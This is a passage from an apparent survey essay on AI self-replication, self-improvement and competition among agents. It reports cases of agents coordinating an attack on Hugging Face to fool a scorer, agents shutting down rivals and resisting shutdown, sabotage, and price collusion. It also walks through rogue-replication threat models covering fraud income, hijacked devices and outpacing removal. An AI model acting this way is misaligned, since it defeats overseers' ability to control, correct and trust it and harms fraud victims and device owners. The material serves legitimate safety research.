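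According to Salib, whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it becomes able to improve itself, recognize the risk, and align a successor.

| Order | What the AI does | Danger to people, at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizes the risk first | Waits until it can both improve and align | Low |
| Improves, recognizes the risk, then learns to align | Improves for a while, then pauses | Moderate |
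| Improves, learns to align, then recognizes the risk | Improves without a pause | High |
| Learns to align first | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib expects AIs to become able to recognize the risk first, then to improve themselves, and then to solve alignment. Most people can follow the argument that powerful AI might be dangerous, few can build a better AI, and nobody has solved alignment. GPT-4 could also explain the danger but was not very good at AI research. If alignment is easier than self-improvement, people would probably solve it soon too, so Salib considers that case fairly safe as well. He predicts that progress will level off once AIs are about as capable as people, at least if the AIs can influence it. Companies can still build better models even if existing ones would object.

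### When the risk is worth taking

Salib treats alignment as something an AI either can or cannot do. But an AI might preserve its goal through small changes even if it could not preserve it through a large one. Suppose each change makes the AI 10 percent more productive and has a 99 percent chance of preserving the goal. After 69 changes, the AI is about 700 times as productive and has a 50 percent chance of still having its original goal. An agent that maximizes expected results would accept every change, because each multiplies the expected result by 1.1 × 0.99, or about 1.09.

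Copying can make self-improvement safer for an AI. It could alter one copy and leave the unaltered ones in control of the fuel and the power switch, much as the AI in Gans's model withholds resources from its research specialists. It might also keep its mind unchanged and get faster hardware. Salib accepts that faster hardware is less risky, but notes that a much faster mind might develop different priorities, and that people might notice an AI building a chip factory.

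Another weakness in Salib's argument is the assumption that an AI that recognizes a risk will act to avoid it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a set of experiments with groups of AI agents, reports that every model tested understood in the abstract that its sources of information have interests of their own, but that the models did not reliably apply this knowledge unless prompted. An AI might similarly be able to explain why building a successor is dangerous and still build one.

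Competition is the most serious difficulty. Suppose the prime-searching program could change itself to copy twice as fast, at some risk of losing its goal. If it has the million units of fuel to itself and doesn't discount the future, it should refuse, because the fuel yields the same number of primes either way. But if a rival program starts at the same time, copies at the same rate and burns the fuel for some other purpose, each gets half. If the first program doubled every five days instead of ten, it would get 99.5 percent. The change is then worth making if the chance of keeping the goal is above a threshold of just over 50 percent, even if the rival never changes.

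If the chance is lower, both programs do best by staying as they are, provided each trusts the other to do the same. But if one has already changed, the other would get only half a percent of the fuel by staying the same, so it should change too, even if it has only a small chance of keeping its goal. Salib suggests that the race among people to build AI may work the same way, with one stable outcome in which everyone builds it and another in which nobody does.

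Salib thinks AIs could avoid such races more easily than people. They might show each other their code, exact copies might predict each other's decisions, and there would be few of them at first. These are real advantages, but they apply to restraint in copying as well as in self-improvement. AI agents have also so far used similar advantages for less reassuring purposes.

### Seven hundred agents with a common aim

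In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a test of hacking skill that each was supposed to complete alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

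Flaws in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible. These agents aimed to fool the automatic scorer into passing them, and METR concluded that the main purpose of the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. They divided up the work, and one agent, at its busiest, was giving out about a tenth of all assignments. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing but would give the group useful information. Some of these agents may have given up little, since they believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway.

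METR describes one agent that took no part in the attack. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that there is no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the group. It suggests that agents already misbehaving were easier to influence because the group helped them justify their actions.

These agents were scored separately, so by Salib's reasoning about exact copies they might have been rivals. But one agent's pass took nothing away from another's, and a trick that fooled the scorer would work for all of them, just as any number of people can use one of Kremer's inventions. The agents also did not copy themselves; OpenAI had started them all. The case is strong evidence that hundreds of agents can pursue a common aim without being told to, but weak evidence about how they would share something scarce. METR also had to rely on AI agents,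 which were often unreliable, for much of its analysis of the transcripts.

### Agents that share a machine

When resources are limited, identical agents can behave much like the competing copies in the forest. In one experiment in *Patterns and problems*, agents had to get their jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They sent it automatic requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. Anthropic attributes such failures partly to the agents' similarity. If one makes a bad decision, most of the others are likely to make it too.

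Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a more severe case, which arose by accident while its model Mythos 5 was working on mathematics problems. A fault sometimes started several agents in the same workspace, where they shared files and a limit on how often they could use certain services. Many of the agents shut down others that were using these resources and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Their tasks did not require them to harm one another, and the conflict arose because they shared resources. Anthropic observed this in only one setting.

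In an experiment by Anthropic, three agents running the same model each had to rewrite a program in a different language. Only one could succeed, and none knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the agents assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. Anthropic ran 120 trials with each model. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most trials ended with one agent locking the others out or without any settlement. With Mythos 5, 98 percent ended in a truce, although in some of these an agent had first won by force and then backed down.

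In several trials the Mythos 5 agents held a contest over which language ran fastest, and the losers gave up their assignments. An agent with a strictly fixed objective would accept such a contest only if losing it still served its goal better than fighting. The truces are therefore encouraging evidence about present AI agents, which can weigh an instruction against other considerations, but weaker evidence about agents that cannot.

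Agents can also restrain themselves when restraint is profitable. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product, each trying to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they still matched one another's prices, because they could see those prices on a public list. In effect, the sellers acted as a single owner would, at their customers' expense.

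### Programs that must earn energy to copy

All these agents came from companies that had trained them to be useful. *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that nobody had designed or given a goal. The experiment started with 16,384 programs made of random bytes. In each round, every program received 24 units of energy and ran alongside a partner. Each instruction used one unit, and the program with more energy was more likely to run the next instruction. A program could reproduce only by writing its own code over its partner's. It could also take its partner's energy, but a fifth of what it took was lost.

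Programs that copied themselves soon emerged, and stealing stayed rare. A program that stole heavily could drain the energy both partners ran on before it finished copying itself. When Jha and colleagues varied how much a thief took and the share lost, thieves made up about a fifth of the programs on average, and the share lost made little difference. "Cooperation" here means only not stealing, since even cooperative programs reproduce by overwriting others.

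In the last experiments, a program received free energy only when its reserves ran low, and had to earn the rest by solving arithmetic problems. The scarcer free energy was, the more problems the programs solved. Two programs that each solved an easy problem alone earned five portions of energy apiece. If both solved a harder problem that used their partner's number, they earned six apiece. But if one solved the harder problem first and its partner then switched to the easy one, the partner got seven and the first program only two. Although a program could gain by switching, the populations came to favor the harder problem, especially when programs interacted only with their neighbors.

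Jha and colleagues used a simpler model to find out why cooperation survived. When the energy gained in an encounter helped decide which program reproduced afterward, thieves took over, even though stealing reduced the total energy. Cooperators took over when only the energy held before the encounter counted. Whether scarcity produces restraint therefore depends on whether energy taken from others improves a program's chance of making the next copy.

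In these experiments, the number of programs stays constant, and using energy does not reduce what the environment can supply later. The programs can leave one another with less energy, but unlike the agents in the forest, they cannot destroy its source.

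## 2023–2026: AI agents that copy themselves

OpenAI had started all the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. An AI agent that could find a machine for itself and start another agent there would be a full replicator, and could multiply like a computer worm. Researchers have tested for this ability since 2023. By late 2026, several models could do this on weakly defended test machines, but nobody knew how far a population of such agents could grow outside a laboratory.

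### Files and machines

A working copy of an AI agent needs the model's weights, software to run the model, a harness, and a machine with enough memory and processing power. The harness is the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and feeds the results back to it.

The weights and the software are files that can be copied quickly. A model with 26 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) fills about 13 gigabytes if each parameter takes half a byte. A 100-megabit-per-second connection transfers that in about 17 minutes, and a 10-megabit-per-second connection in about three hours. But to write anything, a machine has to hold the weights in memory and do a long calculation for every token (a word or part of one). Adding a second copy to a machine already fully busy only slows both down. The number of working copies therefore depends on computing capacity.

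Very small models run on almost any computer, but they are less reliable. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes running a one-billion-parameter model, stored in a 768-megabyte file, on a cheap single-board computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. The model was given three rules and allowed to control three devices. It followed the rules and correctly converted "about a third" to 33, but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. Models small enough to run on almost any machine may be too weak to copy themselves, so self-replication may be limited to the few machines that can run stronger models.

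### Earning the rent

METR published the first detailed tests in December 2023. Megan Kinniment and colleagues tested four simple agents, built on versions of GPT-4 and Claude, on 12 tasks related to gathering resources, copying themselves and adapting to obstacles. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in November 2024 by Joshua Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR, examines how large a population of AI agents could become once the agents were capable enough. In its scenario, a model's weights get loose through theft, a leak or an open release. Agents running on those weights then earn money, spend it on computing power to run more agents, and hide from the authorities. Clymer, Wijk and Barnes found no decisive barrier to a population of thousands or even millions of human-equivalents, where one human-equivalent is enough agents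 to do one person's work.

The main example of how the agents could make money is email fraud in which criminals pose as a company's boss or supplier. With 5 percent of this market, the agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They could rent data-center chips under false identities or buy gaming graphics cards, which shops sell to anyone. These cards account for a large part of the computing power that Nvidia sells for running models.

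If the agents net $200 million a year and rent H100s, a common data-center chip, at $2 an hour, they could afford about 11,400 chips at roughly $17,500 each per year. If each chip runs enough agents to do the work of ten people, the population is about 114,000 human-equivalents. The price and the factor of ten are assumptions, but under them an income of that size could support a population within METR's range.

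Reaching millions is harder because income from fraud is limited. Agents with 5 percent of the market could double their share only 4.3 times before they had all of it. Long before that, they would be competing for the same victims and each would earn less, just as the forest agents gathered less as wood became scarce. Further growth would require other kinds of income or cheaper computing.

The agents would also be unable to use most chips. A few large companies own the data centers that hold most of the best ones, and they can check customers' identities and close suspicious accounts. Thousands of agents could still run on graphics cards and stolen accounts, but rogue agents would probably remain a small minority. A population of 114,000 would be around 1 percent or less of the agents that, by Li and Bye's estimate, two years of hardware production could run on the most capable models.

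### Eleven systems out of 32

METR assumed in its analysis that AI agents could copy themselves. Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in December 2024 that two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, could already do so. Meta's Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) produced a separate running copy of itself in five of ten trials, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) did so in nine of ten.

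In March 2025 Pan and colleagues extended the test to 32 AI systems, and 11 succeeded. The smallest had 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer. They also found that models with greater general capability were better at copying themselves.

A month later, the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups. Sid Black, Asa Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided replication into four abilities: acquiring resources such as money and computing power, obtaining the model's weights, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping it running for a long time. They tested five leading models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, although the models were improving quickly. The models could rent cloud computers, write programs that spread themselves, and extract weakly protected weights. They struggled to pass identity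 checks and to set up copies that kept running reliably.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, and in nine groups on the hardest versions of the tasks. This measure can make an agent look more reliable than it is, because an agent that succeeds on only 6.7 percent of single attempts still has an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. If it had to get four such steps right in a row without retrying any, it would succeed about once in 50,000 attempts. If it could retry each step as often as necessary, it would need only about 60 attempts on average to complete all four. Its success therefore depends heavily on whether failed attempts get it caught.

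A review of the research in October 2026 still found the evidence on self-replication conflicting. Fudan's result and RepliBench's differ mostly in closure, the extent to which a system can supply everything it needs to copy itself. The Fudan systems started on a machine where they could access their own weights and run a second copy, much like von Neumann's machine floating among spare parts. RepliBench also tested whether a model could get the machine, the money and the weights. Both results can therefore be right, because in early 2025 some models could install themselves when they had everything they needed, but none could reliably obtain it.

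### Copies that make more copies

An agent that breaks into other machines doesn't have to pay for them. In May 2026, Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reported tests in which an agent had to break into another computer through a security flaw in a web application, then get a model running there with a copy of its own harness and instructions. The tests covered four kinds of flaw.

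| Model directing the attempt | Model it installed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | Qwen | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | Qwen | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 33% |
| Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 81% |

The smaller Qwen model did better than the larger one and needed only a single A100 data-center chip. A successful copy could repeat the process against a new target, so the number of copies could grow exponentially.

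The 81 percent result is less alarming than it looks because Opus 4.6 was installing Qwen's weights, so its copies were weaker than itself. Anthropic does not release Opus's weights. Suppose every agent can make two attempts before someone removes it, and each attempt by a Qwen copy succeeds a third of the time. Opus 4.6 then leaves 1.6 successors on average, but each of these leaves an average of only two-thirds of a successor, so the line dies out after about five copies. With four attempts each, the Qwen copies would leave 1.3 successors on average, and the population could grow without further help from Opus.

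These agents also needed hosts with powerful chips, which are scarcer and better guarded than most computers. Household electronics are far more plentiful.

### Fifteen television boxes

Zhou and Freeman (2026), of Anthropic, concluded in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across internet-connected household devices. They expect such a replicator to double in number over a period of days. Defenders would struggle to stop it, since disconnecting any one machine would leave the other copies running.

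Their experiments dealt with separate parts of the problem. To find out whether cheap devices can run a useful model, they bought 15 Android television boxes, each with 4 gigabytes of memory, for about $55 each. No single box could hold Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, so each box held a slice of it and passed its results to the next. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day.

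A second experiment tested installation. 爱范儿's *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026), a Chinese technology site's report, says the study divides replication into four stages: finding a target, gaining control of it, running a model on it, and spreading from there. The third stage requires the most intelligence because each type of device needs a different combination of software and produces different errors. An ordinary worm, by contrast, carries fixed instructions for machines its author already knows. Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware, ranging from a hobbyist's circuit board to a Mac and a gaming graphics card.

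The third experiment combined the stages. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes a network of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. The researchers placed an AI worm on one of them and told it to find the others, copy itself to them, and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. No other open-weight model they tested completed the full cycle. The smaller ones could do individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

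The models that could copy themselves were therefore too large to run on the television boxes. Zhou and Freeman expect models small enough for the boxes to gain this ability by the end of 2026. According to 爱范儿's report, they base this on small models' average gain of 13.7 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability. They call the date a rough estimate. It assumes that a small model with the same score as GLM-5.2 will be equally good at long chains of technical steps, which small models have been worst at.

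### Notes for the next generation

The researchers also let each instance of Qwen3.5-9B pass on the code, the working environment and short notes to the next, including what had already failed. Over six generations, the success rate for setting up a model rose from 45 percent to between 61 and 84 percent; the upper figure is often quoted.

The weights stayed the same, so the model itself did not improve, but the copy inherited the notes, as it would inherit an addition to the description in von Neumann's design. Access to advice from Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did not measurably improve Qwen's results, and 爱范儿 reports that the small model often failed to produce useful questions.

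### Two days to prepare a device

Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) gives the study's estimates of how long a model running on such hardware would need to prepare one new device: 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for the 26-billion-parameter Gemma model. The researchers calculated these times from the speed of real television boxes and the amount of computation the setup task requires. They did not time a complete run.

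The setup takes nearly all of the replication time. Even if moving Gemma's weights over a slow home connection took three hours, that would be only 2 to 4 percent of the total, so a faster connection would hardly help. But faster processors, or a model that solves the problem in fewer steps, would shorten the replication time almost in proportion.

### What the test supplied

The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) collects the objections. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. He pointed out that the researchers' own software had started the agents, the agents were instructed to spread, and the target machines required no login. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register raised similar objections. Ethan Mollick,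 a professor at Wharton, took the study as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what models can do.

Kurtzer is right that the agents did not have to break in. Zhou and Freeman say that the missing login makes their success rate an upper limit for real devices. Kurtzer's point about instructions matters less. It is relevant to whether agents would choose to copy themselves, but somebody who wanted an AI worm could give it the same instructions, just as a person wrote and released every earlier worm.

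A more serious limitation is that the directing model, GLM-5.2, ran on a separate server throughout the network test because the imitation devices were too small for it. Disconnecting that server would have stopped the spread, so the test did not demonstrate a replicator without a central off switch.

In the installation test, according to Red Code, Qwen3.5-9B installed Llama 3.1, an older model with eight billion parameters, on the new hardware instead of a copy of itself. If Llama could not carry out the next installation, growth would be only linear. Still, a model that installs another model has shown much of the skill it would need to install itself.

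### A forecast for November 2026

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month forecast. In the story, a company's safety team concludes in January 2027 that its newest model might be able to survive and replicate if it escaped. In a variation on the forecast, the rogue replication scenario, there are already 100,000 rogue instances by November 2026.

Growth in that scenario is not extremely fast. Going from one instance to 100,000 takes 16.6 doublings. If the first instance had started copying on July 1, 2026, and the total had doubled about every eight days, it would have reached 100,000 by mid-November. The setup times for television boxes would allow faster doubling if every attempt found a suitable host.

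The obstacle for rogue AI agents was getting started. In October 2026, a month before the scenario's date, Zhou and Freeman wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted by Saxton). The scenario came close on ability, since open-weight models had by then copied themselves in Palisade's tests and completed the cycle in Anthropic's, but it was much less accurate about numbers. A rogue population could exist undetected, but one as large as the scenario's would be difficult to hide if its members were capable. At ten human-equivalents per H100 and $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 human-equivalents would need 10,000 chips, which would cost about $175 million a year to rent.

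### One attempt every 48 hours

The figures from the Anthropic study are enough for a rough illustration of how fast a population could grow. Suppose each copy tries to set up one more every 48 hours, a fraction q of the attempts succeed, suitable hosts are unlimited, and nobody removes any copies. After t days, one original has become

N = (1 + q)^(t/2)

copies. Setting N to a million and solving for the time gives

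t = 2 × ln(1,000,000)/ln(1 + q)

With q at 45 percent, this is 2 × 13.82/0.372, or about 74 days, with a doubling time of 3.7 days. With q at 84 percent, it is 2 × 13.82/0.610, or about 45 days, with a doubling time of 2.3 days.

If the copies began at 45 percent and improved in equal steps to 84 percent over their first six rounds, they would need about 48 days. The early failures would add little time because most of the growth comes afterward. Further improvement in reliability would also save little time, since even copies that never failed would need 40 days. Halving the time per attempt would halve the total. The next table applies the same two success rates to the study's range of setup times, although the researchers did not measure these rates for the Gemma model.

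| Time per attempt | Days to a million at 45% success | Days to a million at 84% success |
|---|---|---|
| 28 hours (Qwen, fastest) | 43 | 26 |
| 48 hours | 74 | 45 |
| 51 hours (Qwen, slowest) | 79 | 48 |
| 71 hours (Gemma, fastest) | 110 | 67 |
| 150 hours (Gemma, slowest) | 232 | 142 |

All these figures cover only the setup. A copy must first find a device and get into it, and the success rates of 45 and 84 percent do not include that step. If only one attempt in ten reached the setup, q would fall to 4.5 or 8.4 percent, and at 48 hours per attempt the population would need 21 or 11 months to reach a million.

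### When hosts run short

A million copies would also need hardware to run on. 爱范儿 reports an estimate based on Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices that had more than two million at its peak. If one copy of the model needs 15 television boxes, two million boxes could run about 133,000 copies, and a million copies would need 15 million boxes.

Under the epidemic equation for worms, with the growth rates from the illustration, the population would fill nine-tenths of the 133,000 places after about 75 days at 45 percent success, or 46 days at 84 percent, and then almost stop growing. Without that limit, it would reach a million at about the same time. The shortage of hosts therefore makes little difference for about the first two months at the lower success rate, but it eventually holds the population to less than a seventh of that million.

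The number of hosts can grow as people buy new devices and the world's supply of chips increases. A model that needed only five boxes would also have three times as many places to run. But owners and manufacturers can make hosts unavailable. Britain and some other countries have banned default passwords on connected devices, which removes an easy way to break in. The copies would also have to share the remaining devices with ordinary malware, which needs only a tiny fraction of the memory and can spread in seconds.

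### Removing copies

Removal has a larger effect because it acts from the beginning. To hold each copy to one successor on average, defenders would have to remove 31 percent of all copies every two days at the lower success rate, and 46 percent at the higher one.

Experience with ordinary infections suggests that such rates are within reach. 爱范儿 cites research in which Internet providers cut infected customers off from most of the network and told them how to clean their devices. Within 14 days, 92 percent of the infections were gone. Among customers who received no notice, 74 percent of infections disappeared anyway. If removal happens at a constant rate, these figures correspond to losing 30 percent and 17.5 percent of copies every two days. With unlimited hosts and one attempt every 48 hours, the time to reach a million copies becomes:

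| Share removed within 14 days | 45% success | 84% success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 days | 45 days |
| 74% | 154 days | 66 days |
| 92% | 7 years | 111 days |

The most effective clean-up almost cancels the growth at 45 percent success but only delays it at 84 percent. The improvement from passing on notes saved less than a month when nobody removed any copies, but with this clean-up it turns a population that barely grows into one that doubles every 5.6 days.

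When hosts are limited too, removal also reduces the size at which the population levels off. With room for 133,000 copies, the 92 percent clean-up, and devices that stay vulnerable after cleaning, about 54,000 copies would remain at the higher success rate and about 4,000 at the lower. If cleaning also secured devices, the supply of hosts would shrink and the population would eventually die out.

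Real removal rates could be worse than these, because the providers in that research knew which customers had infections, while a new kind of worm might go unnoticed at first. They could also be better, because an AI worm would be conspicuous in some ways. It has to send several gigabytes to every new host, and a model divided among several devices produces constant traffic between them. Red Code lists both as signs that defenders can monitor, along with heavy, long-running computation on devices that normally do little. Defenders would also have more time to respond, because these copies would need a day or more to make a successor, whereas Slammer needed less than nine seconds.

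A copy that runs on 15 boxes is also fragile. Even at the slower removal rate, each box has a 17.5 percent chance of dropping out within two days, so the chance that all 15 last that long is only about 6 percent. The copy would need spare boxes and a way to move a lost slice of the model to one of them, so two million devices would hold fewer copies.

Even if all 133,000 copies survived, they would have little computing power. 爱范儿 reports an estimate that the two million boxes together equal about 40 H100s. Renting that many chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $700,000 a year. The agents in the email-fraud example could rent 285 times as much capacity with their $200 million.

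## 2025–2026: Self-improving software and factories that build factories

An AI agent that hijacks a television box takes over computing power that already exists. A population of agents can also grow by improving its own software so that the same chips run more agents, which uses up processor time and the easier research ideas. A third way to grow is to build more chips, power plants and robots, which uses up ore, land and energy.

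### More researchers on the same chips

I. J. Good argued that machines could design better machines, but left open how much hardware they would need. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines whether AI progress would keep accelerating without new chips if AI systems could replace any remote researcher at a leading AI company.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) divides the loop into two steps. AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and this workforce builds better AI systems. The workforce could be huge from the start, because training a leading model takes far more computation than running it. Eth and Davidson estimate that the hardware used to train such a model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. But if the first automated researchers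 had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the loop by counting research papers. In their example, one AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second and third doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if that pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Growth is exactly exponential when each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last.

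The chips draw the same power throughout. In the identity U = N × u, the number of agents, N, doubles while the computing each one uses, u, halves. All the savings go into more work, as Jevons expected of coal, but total use, U, can't rise because the supply of chips is fixed.

### The returns to research

Eth and Davidson summarize the loop with one number, r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research ever done on it:

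S ∝ E^r

S is the research capacity that the software gets from the fixed chips, and E is cumulative research effort. For S to double once, E must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before. Twice as many researchers are available to do it. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2

times as long as the last. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. In the table, the first doubling takes one month.

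| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (1,024-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 months |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 4.8 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.7 months |

A slowing loop can still be fast at first. With r at 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in the first year.

Economists write the same loop as a growth equation, which separates the reasons why research slows down:

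dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β), with L = C × A

A is the efficiency of the software, L the amount of research labor, C the computing power and δ the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β is positive because ideas get harder to find. Substituting for L gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, growth accelerates when λ is larger than β. In this notation, Eth and Davidson's r is λ/β. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, r is 2 and the exponent of A in the last equation is 1.5. Some papers also call that exponent r, so the two are easy to confuse, but both are above 1 whenever λ is larger than β.

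*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to several sectors, where research in one makes research in the others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together overcome the diminishing returns.

Two feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate progress alone can do so together. Suppose software research has an r of 0.7 and chip research an r of 0.4, the same automated researchers work on both, and better chips go into use immediately. The two values add up to 1.1, so progress accelerates. In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years.

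*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that when companies share improvements, the field can accelerate even if no single company could do so alone.

### How strong the returns are

The best-documented estimate of r comes from image recognition. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch AI compared this with the growth in the number of researchers publishing in the field and got an r of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logical formulas. Eth and Davidson got a rough estimate of around 4 for algorithms in general by comparing efficiency gains of 28 percent a year with growth of about 7 percent in the number of programmers.

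They then adjust the estimate upward. Later improvements, such as fine-tuning a finished model, combine with better training and might double r. New abilities that efficiency measurements miss might double it again. Their best guess for r is between 1 and 4. The two doublings are judgments, though, and the image-recognition figure concerns the compute needed to train a system, while the loop depends on the compute needed to run one. Davidson and Houlden (2025) built a more detailed model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, but both papers draw heavily on the same estimates, so their agreement adds little evidence.

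The model also treats a smarter AI as equivalent to a larger number of less capable ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this assumption implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading researcher in the field. The paper separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the research output per unit of computing on those tasks, and argues that only gains in efficiency work like population growth.

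This objection weakens the case that efficiency alone would be enough. But AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter, so a model that leaves this out may underestimate the speed of progress.

### Experiments need chips too

All the estimates of r come from a period when computing power was growing quickly. Researchers used it to test ideas, and much of their progress may have been due to the growth in hardware. If the number of chips were fixed, a million automated researchers would have to share them for their experiments.

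A small change to the model shows what this objection turns on. Suppose the research done in a month depends on both labor L and the number of experiments X:

research per month = L^a × X^(1−a)

The exponent a measures how much labor contributes to progress. If X stays fixed, progress accelerates only when a × r is above 1, so with an r of 2, a must be above 0.5. If nothing can replace experiments, a is zero and extra researchers don't help. But if better software reduces the resources needed for experiments and for researchers at the same rate, X grows along with L, and an r above 1 is again enough for progress to accelerate.

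Eth and Davidson expect experiments to need less computing power. OpenAI predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from test runs that used less than a thousandth as much as GPT-4 itself. Automated researchers could also find mistakes before a run starts and stop the run once the result is clear.

However, useful experiments may have to grow along with the systems they are meant to improve, because researchers may learn little about a much larger model from tests on a small, old one. They may also have found the easiest ideas each time hardware reached a new scale, which could not continue with fixed hardware. Eth and Davidson lower their estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2, values that correspond in the table to 85 years and about three months. They put the chance of an accelerating software loop at 30 to 60 percent, assuming fixed hardware and no deliberate effort to slow it down, and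 the evidence does not justify a narrower range.

### Why a fixed generation time rules out infinity

In the economists' equation, any exponent above 1 makes capability infinite on a definite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this result depends on two simplifications.

One is the use of a power of A. If progress follows some other function, dA/dt = f(A), the time needed to climb from A₀ to infinity is

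∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

Capability becomes infinite on a definite date only if this integral is finite. The integral equals 1 for A² starting at 1, but is infinite for A ln A, Ord's example of super-exponential growth that stays finite. Ord thinks the A ln A equation is plausible if each researcher contributes in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of researchers, for example because they benefit only slightly from one another's work.

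The other simplification matters more. A differential equation lets each improvement speed up the next one instantly, but an AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can start work. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time, and the proof takes three steps:

1. Each round adds a finite amount to capability.
2. If no round takes less than some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date.
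3. A finite number of finite additions gives a finite total.

Capability is therefore finite on every date, however large the gains are. If each generation adds the square of its own capability, capability grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. Under the corresponding differential equation, dA/dt = A², it becomes infinite after one generation time.

Ord proves that capability becomes infinite within a finite period if, and only if, infinitely many generations fit into that period and their gains add up without limit. The gain per generation may shrink, but the generations must shorten quickly. Generations lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on shorten too slowly, because their sum grows without limit, whereas lengths of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never add up to more than two years. In an example from 1985 by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, computing speed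 doubles in two years, then in one, then in six months, and becomes infinite after four years.

### The floor under the generation time

Eth and Davidson made a similar calculation for training. If the first training run after full automation takes two months and each later run takes 10 percent less time than the one before it, any number of runs would fit into 20 months.

Ord expects the generation time to stop falling somewhere above zero. If each run also makes the AI 50 percent more capable, but no run can take less than ten days, the first 17 runs take about 500 days and make the AI about 985 times as capable. After that, its capability doubles every 17 days. On day 600, when its capability would become infinite without the ten-day minimum, the AI is about 57,000 times as capable as at the start.

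Ord considers it quite plausible that growth will start out exponential at the pace of human research, become super-exponential as AI shortens each round of improvement, and turn exponential again at a faster pace once rounds can't get any shorter. Growth would then level off as capability approaches some limit.

How quickly a round of improvement can be completed depends on what is being improved. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but these changes soon stop helping if the model stays the same. Improving the main phase of training takes months, and finding a successor to the most advanced method of printing chips may take decades. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) adds that a larger gain in one generation need not shorten the next, partly because checking a more capable system may take more effort.

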